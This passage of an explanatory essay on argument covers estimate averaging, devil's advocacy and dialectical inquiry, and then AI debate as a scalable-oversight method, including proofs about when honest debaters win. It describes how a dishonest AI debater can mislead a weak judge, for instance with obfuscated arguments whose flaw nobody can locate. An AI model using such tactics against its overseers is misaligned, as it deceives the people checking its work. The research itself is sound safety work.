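The problem may also be smaller than the 1979 experiment suggested. Guess and Coppock repeated that experiment as one of three large surveys in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020) and found no sign that opposing evidence hardens people's opinions. People may still rate such evidence unfairly while moving a little toward it.

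Experts benefit from the technique too. People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay too close to it, a bias called anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts who listed reasons the number was inappropriate were less affected by it.

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, measured how much accuracy people gain by disagreeing with themselves. They asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. The typical first estimate was wrong by about 130 years. Half of the students then had to assume that each estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was more likely too early or too late, and give a second estimate. The other half simply estimated again. The researchers then averaged each person's two estimates.

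Averaging helps most when the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. Suppose the bridge can safely carry 30 tonnes and the engineer's first estimate is 36. If arguing against herself leads her to 26, the average is 31, and her error falls from 6 tonnes to 1. Any second estimate between 12 and 36 would make the average more accurate than her first estimate, so the second can be wrong by nearly three times as much, in the opposite direction, and still help. But if her second estimate is 40, the average is 38, which is less accurate than her first estimate.

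| Source of the second estimate | Average reduction in error | How often the true date lies between the two |
|---|---|---|
| The same person, asked again | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| The same person, after arguing against the first estimate | 4.1% | 13.6% |
| Another student | 7.1% | 17.6% |

Arguing against oneself therefore improved accuracy a little over half as much as consulting someone else. The gain was small, about five years off an error of 130, and 12 of the 50 students who argued against themselves became less accurate. The difference between the students who argued alone and the pairs was not quite statistically significant.

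The people in each pair never talked to each other, either, so their 7.1% measures the value of a second person's knowledge and independence without debate. For a numerical question such as a weight limit, a council could get this benefit by asking two engineers for separate estimates and averaging them.

White and Antonakis reanalyzed the data in 2013 and found that the special instruction made no difference. Students who just estimated again had repeated their first answer exactly in about 20% of cases, compared with 1% for those who argued against themselves. On a measure that didn't depend on these repetitions, both groups gained about the same from averaging their two answers. Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, reply that the repetitions ought to count, because the instruction is meant to move people from their first answer.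 But they concede that the instruction's advantage depends on how one measures accuracy.

Their reply is reasonable, but a method that works on one sensible measure and not on another can't have a large effect. They also note that waiting before a second estimate increases the gain from averaging. An engineer who can set her notes aside for a week may get much of the same benefit without arguing with others or herself.

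### Appointing an opponent

Managers can assign people on their own team to argue about a plan. In *devil's advocacy*, someone attacks the proposed plan but doesn't have to offer another. In *dialectical inquiry*, which Richard Mason introduced to strategic planning in 1969, a second team builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the two sides debate before settling on a recommendation. In the bridge case, a devil's advocate would look for faults in the plan to close it, while a rival team would have to work out how to keep it open. Researchers usually compare these methods with *consensus*, in which the group talks freely until everyone can accept the result.

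David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy and consensus in a 1986 laboratory study. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy, which both assign people to disagree, led to better recommendations than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry was best at revealing hidden assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were happier with their group and more willing to accept its decision. Lower acceptance is a drawback if the same people have to carry out the plan.

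Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, found that middle managers, who make such decisions for a living, also decided better with dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy than by consensus.

Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, found that groups using either conflict method produced better recommendations than their members did on average. They conclude that both methods make better use of members' abilities than consensus does. Beating the average is a modest achievement, though, since a group could do it simply by adopting its ablest member's plan. Strategy cases also have no provable answer, so "better" means rated higher. Raters may favor recommendations that deal with objections, and groups that have just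 faced objections tend to write recommendations of that kind.

It is less clear which of the two conflict methods works better. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that devil's advocacy worked better than relying on an expert's plan unchallenged, but found no equally clear advantage for dialectical inquiry. Valacich and Schwenk later found, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, that groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose better ones than groups using dialectical inquiry. One possible reason is that a group given two rival plans chooses between them, whereas a group given only criticism of one plan has to look for others.

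Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies from the fifty years after Mason's. The experiments, mostly with students, favor devil's advocacy, while case studies and field studies in organizations favor dialectical inquiry. Fjermestad thinks leadership may partly explain the difference, since organizations have leaders and the experimental groups didn't. The experiments are probably better evidence of whether a method works, because a company that adopts dialectical inquiry can rarely be compared with a nearly identical one that didn't. But a group of students who meet once may be a poor model of a planning department. Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, likewise calls the research on devil's advocates mixed.

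An assigned critic may also be less useful than a sincere one. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups that had a devil's advocate with groups in which one member really disagreed. The groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found a similar difference in an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three members privately preferred the same option beforehand, and in others they disagreed. The researchers also had some groups use devil's advocacy. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favor, and genuine disagreement prevented this better than devil's advocacy did.

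A person who writes out the case against their own plan is also playing a part, and may convince themselves no more than a devil's advocate convinces a committee. So the council would probably get a better test of the closure from the haulage firm than from the engineer's deputy pretending to be the firm. But the deputy has no reason to keep quiet about the date of the load test.

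## How does AI debate work, and which conception does it follow?

Developers train AI systems partly on people's judgments of their answers. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones, even if they couldn't have produced the good ones. For example, anyone can see whether a robot landed a backflip, though hardly anyone could steer it through one joint by joint. The method fails when an answer has a flaw that the judge can't see, because training then rewards the flaw. Checking can also take too much work. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the example of a long legal contract, which a person would have to read carefully from start to finish to produce a single training label. AI debate is a form of *scalable oversight*, the name for methods that let a limited supervisor check the work of a more capable AI system.

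### A game before a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that a second AI system should look for flaws in the first one's answer. The criticism may be flawed too, so the first system can reply, and the two go on until a person can tell who is right. The simplest version works like this:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
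4. A judge reads the debate and picks the winner, perhaps on the instruction to choose whoever "said the most useful true thing".
5. Training makes each debater better at winning, and one side's gain is always the other's loss.

Suppose two debaters are asked where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them sees no way to change the judge's mind and resigns. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because a debater who abandons an argument loses. The debaters are supposed to find the one line of argument that decides the question, rather than list everything relevant to it, such as the beaches and the weather.

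In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), one debater's expected payoff is the probability that the judge accepts its claim, and the other's is one minus that probability. If the probability is 0.7, their expected payoffs are 0.7 and 0.3. Since human judges are expensive, a model trained to predict their verdicts can judge most of the training debates.

After training, a user can take the answer from step 2 without running the debate, because the model should have learned to give answers it could defend. That is a large assumption. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) criticizes the literature for not addressing how to ensure that a model trained this way learns to answer correctly.

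The proposal depends on the hypothesis that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a picture of a cat that both debaters can see but the judge can't. Each debater may reveal one pixel to the judge. Bob claims that the animal is a dog. Alice says truthfully that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, so Bob has to say that the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each lie forces Bob to tell another, until he denies something that Alice can prove by revealing her pixel.

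If the bet is right, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the bet is right for a given kind of debate. Even if it is, a liar may beat a weak opponent. A debate follows a single path through all the arguments the two sides could have made, and it is good evidence about the other paths only if both debaters are strong enough to have chosen well.

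### How far is it a critical discussion?

AI debate has a proponent, an opponent and turns, but it differs from a critical discussion on most other points. On some of them it is closer to one person testing an argument alone:

| | Critical discussion | AI debate | Solitary testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The parties, by retracting a standpoint or a doubt | A judge | The person doing the testing |
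| Aim | To resolve a difference of opinion | A correct verdict | A well-founded judgment |
| Shared premises | The parties agree on them at the opening | No stage settles them | Nobody else has to share them |
| Changing one's mind | Compulsory after a conclusive attack | Usually means losing | Allowed at any time |
| Source of objections | The other party | Often a copy of the same model | The same person |

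A debater earns its reward from the judge, so it gains nothing by convincing the other debater and has no reason to admit defeat while the judge might still side with it. Neither a debater nor a party to a critical discussion has to believe the view it defends, but the party to a critical discussion must retract its standpoint if the defense fails. AI debate is closer to Rescher's formal disputation, in which a determiner rules on the thesis, than to critical discussion.

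Irving and colleagues let debaters choose their own answers, even the same one, so that the rules never force a debater to lie. Later researchers have often assigned the sides. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave one debater a true statement to defend and the other a false one. They also required each debater to keep a consistent position, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift toward the same one.

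An audience member at the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* suggested a format more like peer review, in which authors argue for what they believe. The speaker replied that we can usually assume people believe what they say they want to argue for, but that we shouldn't assume this about a language model. A criminal trial, where everyone's motives are suspect, is the better comparison. This is a good reason not to rely on a model's choice of side. But when only one of two answers is correct, assigning sides guarantees that one debater argues for the wrong answer.

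Debaters can find common ground as they go, which makes the lack of an opening stage less of a problem. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics that the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow their dispute to one step, where both accept three statements about "functors" and disagree only about whether a fourth follows. A judge who knows some basic mathematics may be able to see that it does without knowing what a functor is.

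But the judge has to accept the premises too. Irving and colleagues worry about arguments whose premises both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. The epistemic objection to pragma-dialectics therefore applies mainly to the judge. If two debaters both think that the most handsome candidate should win an election, they won't persuade a judge who disagrees, but a judge who shares their view probably won't question it unless one of the debaters sees an advantage in attacking it.

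Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, designed a protocol much closer to a critical discussion. Two models start with different answers. On each turn they look for the *crux*, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends, and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or run out of turns, and the judge checks the result. Both models may settle on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap". Siegel and Biro said the same could happen to any two people who follow the rules of a critical discussion.

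The protocol assumes that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. Jiang and colleagues say that debate would be just as vulnerable to a dishonest model. Debate seems less vulnerable than that, because it at least rewards each model for exposing the other, while two dishonest models that are free to agree have no opponent to expose them.

"Multi-agent debate" usually refers to a different kind of method. *MADA-RL* (2026) uses "debate" for several copies of a model that show one another their answers and revise them over several rounds. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, distinguish debate before a judge from methods of this kind, in which the models discuss a question in turn and then take a majority vote. The models aren't rewarded for beating one another. The aim is a more accurate answer, but the person asking still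 has to take it on trust.

A person can also be one of the parties. In *Toward Reasonable Parrots*, Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues (2025) use the four stages of a critical discussion to criticize a chatbot. Posing as a child, they asked ChatGPT how to convince their parents to buy a new smartphone. ChatGPT produced a plan without asking why the child wanted one, and so skipped the opening stage. They would prefer chatbots that question users to improve the users' own reasoning.

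### One model on both sides

AI debate follows the procedural conception in its form but the inquiry conception in its aim. The judge needs good reasons for the verdict, but the debaters don't need to end up agreeing. Both debaters can be the same system. Irving and colleagues suggest giving them the same *weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training, so that neither is capable enough to tell lies that the other can't refute. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 on both sides.

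Irving and colleagues also consider letting each debater see the other's *activations* (the intermediate results of its computation) from earlier turns, which they describe as "one agent competing against itself". Deliberate lies would then be trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues explicitly connect AI debate with dialectic in *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*. They draw on Rescher, and they trained a single model, DebateGPT, to simulate whole debates.

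Having two copies of one model debate removes one reason why a debate and a solitary calculation can reach different results. When the engineer didn't know the age of the load test, the haulage firm could win by keeping quiet about it. Two copies have the same information, so neither can win this way. But they also share any gaps, so if the model has no information about the driver who felt the deck move, neither copy will mention him. A judge still decides which arguments defeat which, and the judge may have less information than the copies.

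The judge may also have to weigh several considerations, which is awkward when a debate follows only one line of argument. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater summarize all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly if the considerations combine in a way as simple as addition, but may not work otherwise. Suppose one debater scores the cracks at 6 points for closing the bridge and the load test at 2 points against. The other can challenge either number. But if the cracks appeared after the test, they make the test count for less, so the judge can't check the two numbers separately.

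### Doing without a second debater

If one model can argue both sides, a full debate may be unnecessary. Researchers have tried several simpler formats, shown here with the question of whether the bridge is safe for lorries:

| Format | What happens | Who looks for flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | A model argues that the bridge is safe, and the judge may question it | The judge |
| Single critique | A model argues that the bridge is safe, a critic comments once, and the judge decides | A separate critic |
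| Self-critique | A model says that the bridge is safe, looks for errors in its answer and revises it | The same model |
| Rehearsed opposition | A model argues that the bridge is safe, argues against that, then decides between the two | The same model in another role |

Consultancy is the usual comparison for debate. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the consultant scores only if the judge picks its answer. This biases the consultant but gives it some reason to cooperate, since a judge who notices evasion can rule against it. Carro and colleagues assign the consultant an answer, which may be false. Elasky and colleagues point out that assigning answers can make consultancy look artificially weak. In their "open consultancy", the model defends its own answer.

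They also let the critic in a debate agree with the first model's answer. The full format includes rebuttals. Without them, the debate is a single critique, which resembles devil's advocacy in a committee, except that the critic doesn't have to find fault.

Self-critique needs only a few prompts. In an example from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (2026), the model is prompted to give an answer, then to check it for errors in logic or common sense, and then to improve it based on its own criticism. The model doesn't have to build a case for the other side at any of these steps.

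Several methods from 2026 require a model to test its own answers against alternatives. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) has a model write a thesis, an antithesis and a synthesis, and takes an answer only from the synthesis. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), the model practises by comparing two of its own answers to the same question. Some models seem to do something similar without instructions. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) examined the reasoning that models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out before answering, and found questions with answers, clashes between viewpoints and attempts to reconcile them.

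Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, turned this into a training method. The model answers a question. In a separate context, and without seeing the correct answer, it then argues against what it said, even if it was right. Finally it returns to its first role, rules on whether the objection's answer is correct, and answers again. The rewards work as follows:

| First answer | Objection's answer | What the model does | Score |
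|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Rejects the objection and keeps its answer | 2.4 |
| Right | Wrong | Accepts the objection and changes its answer | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Right | Accepts the objection and changes its answer | 1.4 |
| Wrong | Right | Rejects the objection and keeps its answer | −0.5 |

The scoring penalizes the model equally for giving up a right answer and for rejecting a correct objection, because penalizing only the first would teach it to keep its answers even when they are wrong. The model earns nothing for the objection itself, so it has no incentive to raise weak ones. This method is a more disciplined version of the engineer's notes. But someone has to know the correct answers to assign these scores, and scalable oversight is meant for questions where the supervisor doesn't know them.

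### Questioning a single model

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, September 2026) analyzes what a person can establish by questioning one model, much as a judge does in consultancy. In computer science, an *interactive proof* is an exchange in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. Chen and colleagues also study proofs with a single prover, because debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the person is the verifier, and only the checks that the person carries out count, however persuasive the model's explanation is.

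Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement for this to be true, such as Lee's two sessions not overlapping. In each round, she picks one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If Lee is due to speak from 10:00 to 10:30 and again from 10:15, the organizer rejects the claim.

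To decide when to accept it, she keeps a running score:

1. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check she does correctly, and *c* the lowest chance that she does the check correctly.
2. A false claim then passes with a chance of at most *p* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).
3. The score starts at 1. Each pass divides it by *p*, and a failure sets it to 0.
4. To keep the risk of accepting a false claim below 5%, she accepts when the score reaches 1/0.05 = 20.

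This works because the score of a false claim doesn't grow on average. It is multiplied by 1/*p* with a chance of at most *p*, and otherwise falls to 0. Because the score averages no more than 1, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, whatever the model outputs.

With 100 requirements and a single conflict, a random check has only a 1% chance of hitting the conflict. If the organizer does 90% of her checks correctly, *p* is 0.991, and she needs 332 passes in a row. She would do better to go through the whole list twice, which takes 200 checks and would miss the conflict only 1% of the time if her mistakes are independent. Random checks are far more useful when each has a good chance of exposing an error. For example, a quick test of matrix multiplication catches a wrong result at least half the time, so five passes are enough if the person rarely slips. Every extra check also gives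 a true claim another chance to fail. If the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly 98% of the time on each of five rounds, the person accepts a true claim about 90% of the time.

Like Aristotle's questioner, the organizer can test a claim without being an expert. Aristotle's questioner couldn't infer much from failing to find a contradiction, but the organizer gets a definite amount of evidence when a claim passes, because a false claim has a known chance of failing each check. The method would work for the claim that the engineer copied every measurement correctly from the inspection report, but not for the claim that the council should close the bridge, because nobody can write a list of simple requirements such that every bad recommendation breaks at least one.

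## When do the rules of AI debate provably favour the honest side?

The conference organizer could test the model's claim because she had a complete list of what would make it true. Many claims depend on far too many smaller claims for anyone to list, let alone check. AI debate is supposed to help because an opponent can point the judge to the one smaller claim that is wrong. Since 2018, computer scientists have tried to prove when an honest debater can reliably do this.

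### A judge who checks one step

Irving and colleagues proved the first result of this kind, and they illustrate it by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below a million. The true number is 78,498. The judge can add, subtract and test whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to test a million of them. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice says how many of the primes are in the lower half of the range, and the judge subtracts to get her figure for the upper half.
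2. Her total is wrong, so at least one of these two figures is wrong. Bob says which.
3. Alice splits that half in two, and Bob again picks a part with a wrong figure.
4. After about 20 rounds only one number is left, and the judge tests it.

If Alice lies about the total, she must also lie about some single number, and Bob can trace the lie to that number. If she tells the truth throughout, he has no false claim to expose. Doubling the range adds only one round, so the same method works for ranges too large for any computer to search number by number.

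The general theorem uses terms from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory they need. A single AI system that proposes solutions is enough for problems that are hard to solve but whose solutions are easy to check, like a sudoku. Each further reply in a debate lets the judge settle harder problems. If the debate may grow longer as the question does, perfect play settles every problem in the class *PSPACE*. These are the problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. One example is working out who wins a board game of limited length if both sides play perfectly.

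Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and don't expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE. They also point out that if the dispute is about a simulation with random steps, Alice can choose outcomes that are each plausible but almost impossible together, so repeated halving will never reach a false step.

The most troublesome assumption is that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob has to know which half contains the wrong figure, and finding that out may be as hard as counting the primes himself.

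### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes what happened when people debated physics questions under similar rules. They found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to block them. For example, they used *cross-examination*, which lets a debater question a separate copy of the opponent that doesn't know how the debate continued. This could catch an opponent who kept shifting the meaning of a statement. (With unlimited debaters, cross-examination also extends the 2018 theorem to a larger class of problems, NEXP.) But they had no fix for *obfuscated arguments*, which contain a fatal flaw that neither debater can locate.

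Suppose the haulage firm argues that the bridge is safe because each of its 10,000 rivets is sound. The engineer has measured how the deck vibrates and knows that one rivet must be loose, but not which one. If the rules make her choose half of the bridge, then half of that half, and so on down to a single rivet, she will almost certainly end up at a sound one. The judge inspects it and the firm wins, even if the firm doesn't know where the loose rivet is either.

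Barnes and Christiano give the example of a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater can still insist that it has no factors below a certain size and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but can't reliably say which without being able to factor the number.

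They doubt that this example would defeat a real debate, because the honest side could explain why its own proof is much easier to search for mistakes. Their physics arguments were harder to tell apart, since the honest ones were long too. Two honest arguments already had around 30 steps each when less than half of each was written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single step. Even 99% is not enough for a long argument, because if each of 100 necessary steps independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%.

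The judge sees a long argument, one debater who says it is probably fine, and another who says it must contain a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust only arguments that are small enough to search for flaws, or robust enough to fail only if they contain many. This excludes much of what experts know. An expert may be rightly 90% sure of something from long experience but unable to write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step.

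### Writing the whole argument out

One response, proposed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, is to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge, so that Bob can search it. Bob reads all of it and points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. In the rivet example, the firm would have to supply a close-up photograph of every rivet, and the engineer would go through all 10,000 and pick one for the judge to examine.

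The method is "doubly efficient" because it saves work for both the debaters and the judge. An honest debater needs to do little more work than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

People don't always agree, so one version of the protocol uses estimates of what percentage would make a given judgment. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has been told to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. She leaves one out and estimates that 75% of people would call it flawed. If Bob objects, the question goes to human raters. Alice wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins. The proof requires that small errors in these percentages can't add up to a large change in the final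 answer. The researchers also wrote a version of this proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

A fixed number of judgments can still be very large. If the final answer shifts by no more than the largest error in the percentages, the published protocol has to detect errors as small as 1 in 600. By the proof's figures, this takes about 20 million ratings for one disputed step. Theorists rarely try to make such figures small. A developer would surely use far fewer ratings, but then the guarantee wouldn't apply as it stands.

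The more serious limitation, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, is that a model may reach an answer by a short route of its own when the version people can check is too long for it ever to write out. The debaters then have to split the claim into parts and explore only some of them, which brings back the problem of a hidden flaw that the honest debater can't locate.

### Estimating instead of finding

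*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this with that sub-claim until the judge decides the last one. Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and loses points if she didn't.

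Suppose Alice's claim needs ten sub-claims, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which one. Bob can say that each is 90% likely to be true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the sub-claim is true and she gains 0.1 points, but one time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9. On average she gains nothing, so the obfuscated argument no longer benefits her. If all ten sub-claims are true, Alice knows it, and Bob still says 90%, she gains 0.1 every time.

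This works less well as the number of sub-claims grows. If the main claim depends on all of 1,000 sub-claims, Bob could give each a probability of 99.9% and still insist that the main claim is false. An honest Alice would then gain only 0.001. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee an honest prover a win only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims make only a small difference to the main claim. If all her arguments are unstable, she loses even when she is right. They accept this because the judge can't distinguish a sound unstable argument from an unsound one. They also suggest leaving mathematical sub-claims, which depend on every step, to a proof checker.

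The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the result on any particular one may be wrong. The proof's bound on Bob's workload grows so fast with the number of sub-claims that ten at a time would multiply it by more than a billion. The proof constructs Bob by a procedure that needs the right answers, so it shows that a good enough Bob exists, but not that training will produce him.

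The main theorem in the first version contained an error in how the paper defined stability. The computer scientists Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed it, and they joined the paper as co-authors for the revised version of July 2026.

### How many errors would overturn the claim?

In October 2026 the same three and Jonah Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) lets Bob win either by showing that Alice's argument depends too heavily on a few sub-claims or by picking a sub-claim at random and catching her in a lie.

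Their example is a claim that counts as true if a majority of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 60 papers and Alice says that 40 support the claim. If the claim is false, no more than 30 really do, so she has misreported at least 10, a quarter of those she cites. Bob picks one of her 40 at random and has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching her. He doesn't need to know in advance which reports are false. If he could make 16 such checks independently, he would catch her about 99% of the time.

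Now suppose Alice says 50 out of 99 papers support the claim. A single error would overturn that majority, and checking one of the 50 at random might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure, but under the rules he can win just by showing how few errors it would take to overturn the majority.

Li and colleagues measure this with a quantity called *fractional block sensitivity*. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, chosen so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the main claim has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that meets this condition. In the first example, at least 10 of Alice's 40 reports must be wrong, so each of the 40 gets a weight of 1/10 and the other 20 papers get none, for a total of 4. Bob chooses what to check in proportion to the weights, and his chance of finding an error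 is at least 1 divided by the sensitivity.

| Alice's argument | Errors needed to overturn it | Chance that one check finds an error | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 of 60 papers support the claim | 30 | 1 in 2 | 2 |
| 40 of 60 papers support it | 10 | 1 in 4 | 4 |
| 50 of 99 papers support it | 1 | 1 in 50 | 50 |
| All 10,000 rivets are sound | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |

(The third column gives the chance when Alice has made only as many errors as she needs.)

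The parties agree on a maximum sensitivity before they start. If Alice stays below it, the debate moves to the sub-claim that Bob picked, which she may have to divide up in turn. The proof that he can catch her takes only a few steps:

1. If Alice's main claim is false but follows from her answers to the sub-claims, some of those answers must be wrong.
2. Correcting all the wrong ones would overturn the main claim, so together they have a weight of at least 1.
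3. If the sensitivity is 4, Bob therefore has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking one of them.
4. Alice then has to defend a false sub-claim, and the same reasoning applies one level down.

With a sensitivity of 4 at each level, Bob's chance is 1 in 4 after one level, 1 in 16 after two and 1 in 64 after three. In general, it is 1 in *ρ*^*d*, where *ρ* is the sensitivity and *d* is the number of levels. Checking everything would take far longer, because if each claim divides into 60 sub-claims, three levels produce 216,000 final questions.

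A lying Alice will still win most single debates of this kind. With three levels, she may escape detection 63 times out of 64, and Bob then needs about 190 repetitions to have a 95% chance of catching her. The rules favor honesty because an honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, while a dishonest one sometimes does. That may be enough to train a model over many debates, but it doesn't justify trusting the verdict of a single debate.

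Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better with the same breakdown of a claim if it uses human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. Suppose the argument has three levels, each division has a sensitivity of at least 4, and no two final questions are the same. Being right at least 95% of the time then requires at least 58 answers, including Bob's own predictions of what people would say, even if Bob is honest and the whole argument is in view. Doubly-efficient debate is consistent with this, because the judge asks very little but Bob has to examine everything. Needing fewer answers would require knowing something about how people arrive at their judgments. Some stronger mathematical protocols would require someone to read the "code" behind human judgment, which Li and colleagues think is implausible.

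Chen and colleagues need similar robustness for their protocol, which uses only one AI system. One of their results applies when the answer would stay the same if a small fraction of the human judgments behind it changed. Li and colleagues show that this condition is a special case of low sensitivity, the case where Bob would check every judgment with equal probability.

### Honesty whatever the other side does

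The new protocol also gives each debater a stronger reason to be honest. In prover-estimator debate, every dishonest Alice loses on average to some Bob, but it may have to be a different Bob for each Alice. Similarly, in rock-paper-scissors, every fixed choice loses to another, but no choice beats all the others. When one player commits to a strategy and the other then responds, game theorists call the result a *Stackelberg equilibrium*.

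In the protocol of Li and colleagues, honesty is a *dominant strategy*, meaning it is best whatever the other side does. Bob can calculate the weights and pick a sub-claim without a theory of how Alice lies. This matters in training because both debaters keep changing. A strategy that Bob learned against an earlier version of Alice may be useless against a later one, but a dominant strategy remains best. The guarantee holds for each question, not just on average.

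Some true claims can't win under these rules. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support Alice's claim, she is right but still loses. Li and colleagues think people should be suspicious of any argument that combines many rough human judgments and depends on every one. That is reasonable for a review of published studies, but it is awkward for a claim that a bridge is safe, which may be true only if all of the bridge's critical parts are sound. An engineer can sometimes solve this problem by designing the bridge to tolerate some faults. If it would stand unless at least 1,000 of its 10,000 rivets were loose, the sensitivity would be 10 and a few dozen inspections would be good evidence.

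### How little the judge has to read

The judge sees only a tiny part of the argument in most of these protocols. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how small that part can be. It defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to reach the right verdict.

Suppose Alice and Bob dispute a computation with about a million steps, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob names one he says is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob means, one bit for Alice's result and two for the values that went into it, for a total of 23. For a billion steps, the total would be 33.

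The main theorem is that a judge can settle every problem in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a fixed hint allowed for each length of question, by reading a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can do fundamentally better. If the answer depends on every bit of a question a million bits long, the judge has to read at least 20 bits. Letting the judge choose at random what to read doesn't help with these problems.

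These figures assume all-powerful debaters, so they don't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. A bit is also a poor measure of human effort, since the one disputed step in a real debate might take a metallurgist all afternoon to check. But the figures suggest that the judge's reading time need not be the main obstacle. Making sure that Bob can find the right step is harder.

### What the proofs assume about the judge

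All these theorems treat a human's answer to a small enough question as correct. When Bob picks one of Alice's papers, the judge's decision settles whether she misreported it. The debaters also need to predict the judge's answers fairly accurately. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* allows for raters who disagree with one another, but leaves open what happens if they are consistently wrong about some questions.

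Irving suggests treating debate as a shortcut for a much larger process in which people would judge every branch of the argument. The shortcut is safe if the larger process would give good results even when slightly disturbed, and if training for debate produces one of those results. Consistent human bias can make the larger process itself go wrong. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* explicitly assumes that the larger process is safe given the answers people actually give, including their mistakes.

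The epistemic objection to pragma-dialectics therefore applies to these proofs too. They show that a weak judge can reach the same verdict as a complete examination by that judge's own standards, but not that those standards are good. If the judge believes in the gambler's fallacy, a debater who relies on it counts as honest.

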